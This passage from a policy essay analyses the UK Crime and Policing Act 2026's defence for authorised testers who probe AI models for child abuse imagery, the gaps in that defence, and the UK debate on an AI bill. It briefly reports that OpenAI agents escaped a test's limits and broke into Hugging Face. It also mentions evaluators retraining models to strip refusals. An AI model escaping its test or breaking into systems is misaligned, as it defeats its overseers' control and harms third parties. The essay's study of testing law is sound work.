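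That purpose was too narrow for most safety testing. The bill defined an image-generator as a thing "made or adapted for use" in creating the images. A commercial image model is not made or adapted for that use, even if a determined user could misuse it, so a developer testing its own product might not have counted as investigating an image-generator. The distinction is sound for defining a crime, because it separates people who build a tool for abuse from companies whose general tool has a weakness, but it is a poor way to decide who may run a test.

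The government replaced the power with two new clauses, which became sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Section 111 lets the Secretary of State make regulations that provide defences for people whom ministers authorise to carry out "technology testing activities". The first limb of the definition covers investigating whether somebody made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material. The second limb, which is the one an ordinary developer needs, covers testing a technology to see "whether it may be used to create, or facilitate the creation of," such material.

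The new power also covers more than images of children. *Crime and Policing Bill* (Hanson, 2025), a letter from the Home Office minister Lord Hanson to the opposition's spokesman, lists extreme pornography, intimate images made without consent, and advice on grooming. The table shows what ministers could authorise under each version.

| What the tester does | Clause 63 before the amendment | Sections 111 and 112 |
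| --- | --- | --- |
| Examines a model that an offender trained on abuse images | Yes | Yes |
| Checks whether a commercial image model can produce abuse images | Doubtful, as nobody made the model for that | Yes |
| Checks whether a chatbot gives advice on grooming | No | Yes |
| Trains a filter on the illegal images a test produced | Doubtful | Unclear |

This is one of the better definitions of testing in the three jurisdictions. It covers a model's capability, meaning what the model can be used to do, so a model that usually refuses still needs testing. It does not name red-teaming, benchmarks or any other method, so an expert's improvised attack and a fixed list of prompts both qualify. The drafters plainly intended this breadth. They left the conditions for testing to ministers, explaining that AI changes quickly and the conditions are likely to be technical.

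It also allows for evaluators who retrain a model to remove its refusals, as the EU's code of practice lets them do. Doing this to an image model might count as "adapting" it into an illegal generator. Section 112 lists the new image-generator offence among those the defence can cover, so ministers can authorise this kind of test too.

### Gaps in the defence

The last row of the table matters because testing a model does not change it. The definition includes activities "in connection with" testing, which should protect a tester who keeps an illegal image long enough to report it, as well as a second round of tests to check a repair. It less clearly covers using the images to train a filter, because the purpose of that is to fix the product. Developers can often avoid the problem by training the model to refuse the prompts that produced the images, since those prompts are only text. The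 regulations could clarify how far the protection extends.

The list of offences has a smaller gap. Elsewhere in the same Act, Parliament created three new offences of possessing realistic pornographic images of strangulation, sex between relatives, or sexual activity with a child under 16. Section 112 includes the first offence but omits the other two. A tester looking for extreme pornography could accidentally get an image of sex between relatives. The omission looks like an oversight in a bill that grew as it went through Parliament, though it may be intentional. The Home Office had asked for a power to amend the list in case later legislation "inadvertently fails" to update it, and ministers can correct the omission by regulations. The older offences would also cover many of the images of children.

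More seriously, the Act by itself protects nobody. The bill received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026 (SHLA, *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, 2026), and the power to make regulations came into force on 29 June. Before anyone can rely on the defence, both Houses must approve the regulations and the Secretary of State must authorise the tester. Parliament will not vote on individual authorisations. The regulations may attach conditions, charge fees and make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine.

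The image-generator offence was also not yet in force in the August text of the Act. But the 1978 offence has applied throughout, so a company that starts testing before it has an authorisation still risks committing that offence.

The delay is awkward for British companies that sell image generators in the EU, where providers have needed reasonable safeguards against this material since 2 December 2026. EU legislators accepted that testers may have to generate the material, but left any legal defence for them to national law. Until a British company has its authorisation, it must have effective safeguards for its EU customers but can't test them in the UK without legal risk.

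### A permission that sounded like a duty

Announcements of the amendment promised more than the text provides. In *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, the UK government said ministers would work with industry and charities "to ensure AI models cannot be misused" to make such images. In the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, also spoke of ensuring that AI systems "can be made safe at the source". No test can ensure either outcome. The overstatement appears only in the publicity. The statutory question is whether a technology "may be used" to make such images, which a single positive result can establish.

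MLex's *AI developers to face new UK testing rules* (2025), a summary for lawyers and lobbyists, said that developers would "face new obligations" and that approved testers would have the power to inspect models. Both claims are wrong. The Act lets authorised people test without committing a crime, but it doesn't require anyone to test or give a charity the right to access a developer's model. A compliance officer who relied on the summary might have prepared for inspections unnecessarily.

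Some campaigners wanted the duty that the summary described. Rani Govender of the children's charity NSPCC welcomed the change but argued that testing should be mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*. Her argument is strong once the defence exists, because the legal risk was the best excuse for not testing. Under the Act as passed, a developer breaks no testing rule if it never looks for the fault, or if it finds the fault and releases the model anyway, though in the second case it may face other laws.

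The British defence, in section 111, therefore protects the tester from liability for the test itself, while the defences linked to red-teaming in Colorado's 2024 law and in Texas protect a company from liability for a violation that its tests uncover.

### Will there be an AI bill?

Pressure for a general law grew in the autumn of 2026. In July several OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough and how confident ministers were that developers' evaluations before release were "sufficiently robust" (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The second question is better than asking whether the companies had tested at all. In late September Narayan reportedly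 said that testing AI was not enough and that countries must build up their defences (Stan, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*, 2026).

On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for legislation on AI. Its chair, Alex Sobel, asked for a law covering the whole supply chain and a single regulator able to enforce it (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). One of the committee's 20 recommendations would place due diligence duties on both AI developers and businesses that use AI (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). Such a duty would concern a company's conduct, like the duty of "reasonable care" in the last version of California's SB 1047.

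The Commons business committee used language closer to that of testing. It identified ten gaps in British law, and sensibly treated access to models, independent verification of safety claims and evidence before release as three separate matters. The chapter on the last of these is headed "Pre-release safety evidence", but the summary describes the gap as an absence of "safety-proof evidence". The change from evidence to proof has no legal effect in a committee's summary, though a drafter in a hurry is more likely to read the summary than the chapter.

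The prime minister, Andy Burnham, responded on 30 November in a statement titled *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). It sets out four principles for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to secure during its G20 presidency in 2027. The statement's domestic measures include a cabinet committee on AI and a bill on cyber security, but no bill on AI.

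The first principle is that AI "does what we want", and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. But on the same day, Burnham published a letter in which the leaders of the AI Security Institute told him that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently behaves as its developers intend (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). They added that no reliable evidence suggests today's safety techniques can ensure the safety of more capable systems. They also warned that current methods have "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, 2026, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

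The first principle is compatible with the letter as a goal. But if a statute made it a condition of selling a model, developers would have to do something that the government's experts had just told the prime minister nobody knows how to do. A workable clause might instead require developers to look for behaviour they did not intend, report it, and keep the means to shut a model down.

The third principle does not specify what kind of check the government wants. In the written statement, independent experts "can check developers are managing those risks". Burnham called this "independent verification" when he spoke to MPs, and suggested that the experts might work inside the laboratories, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). An expert could check how a developer manages risk by reading its records, as an auditor in Illinois will, without running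 the model. But the statement also offers companies the institute's help with "independent evaluation of their AI models", which is a different service. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, pointed to a practical obstacle at the hearing when he said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence.

The principles are not yet binding, so there is still time to choose between the two kinds of check. The institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.
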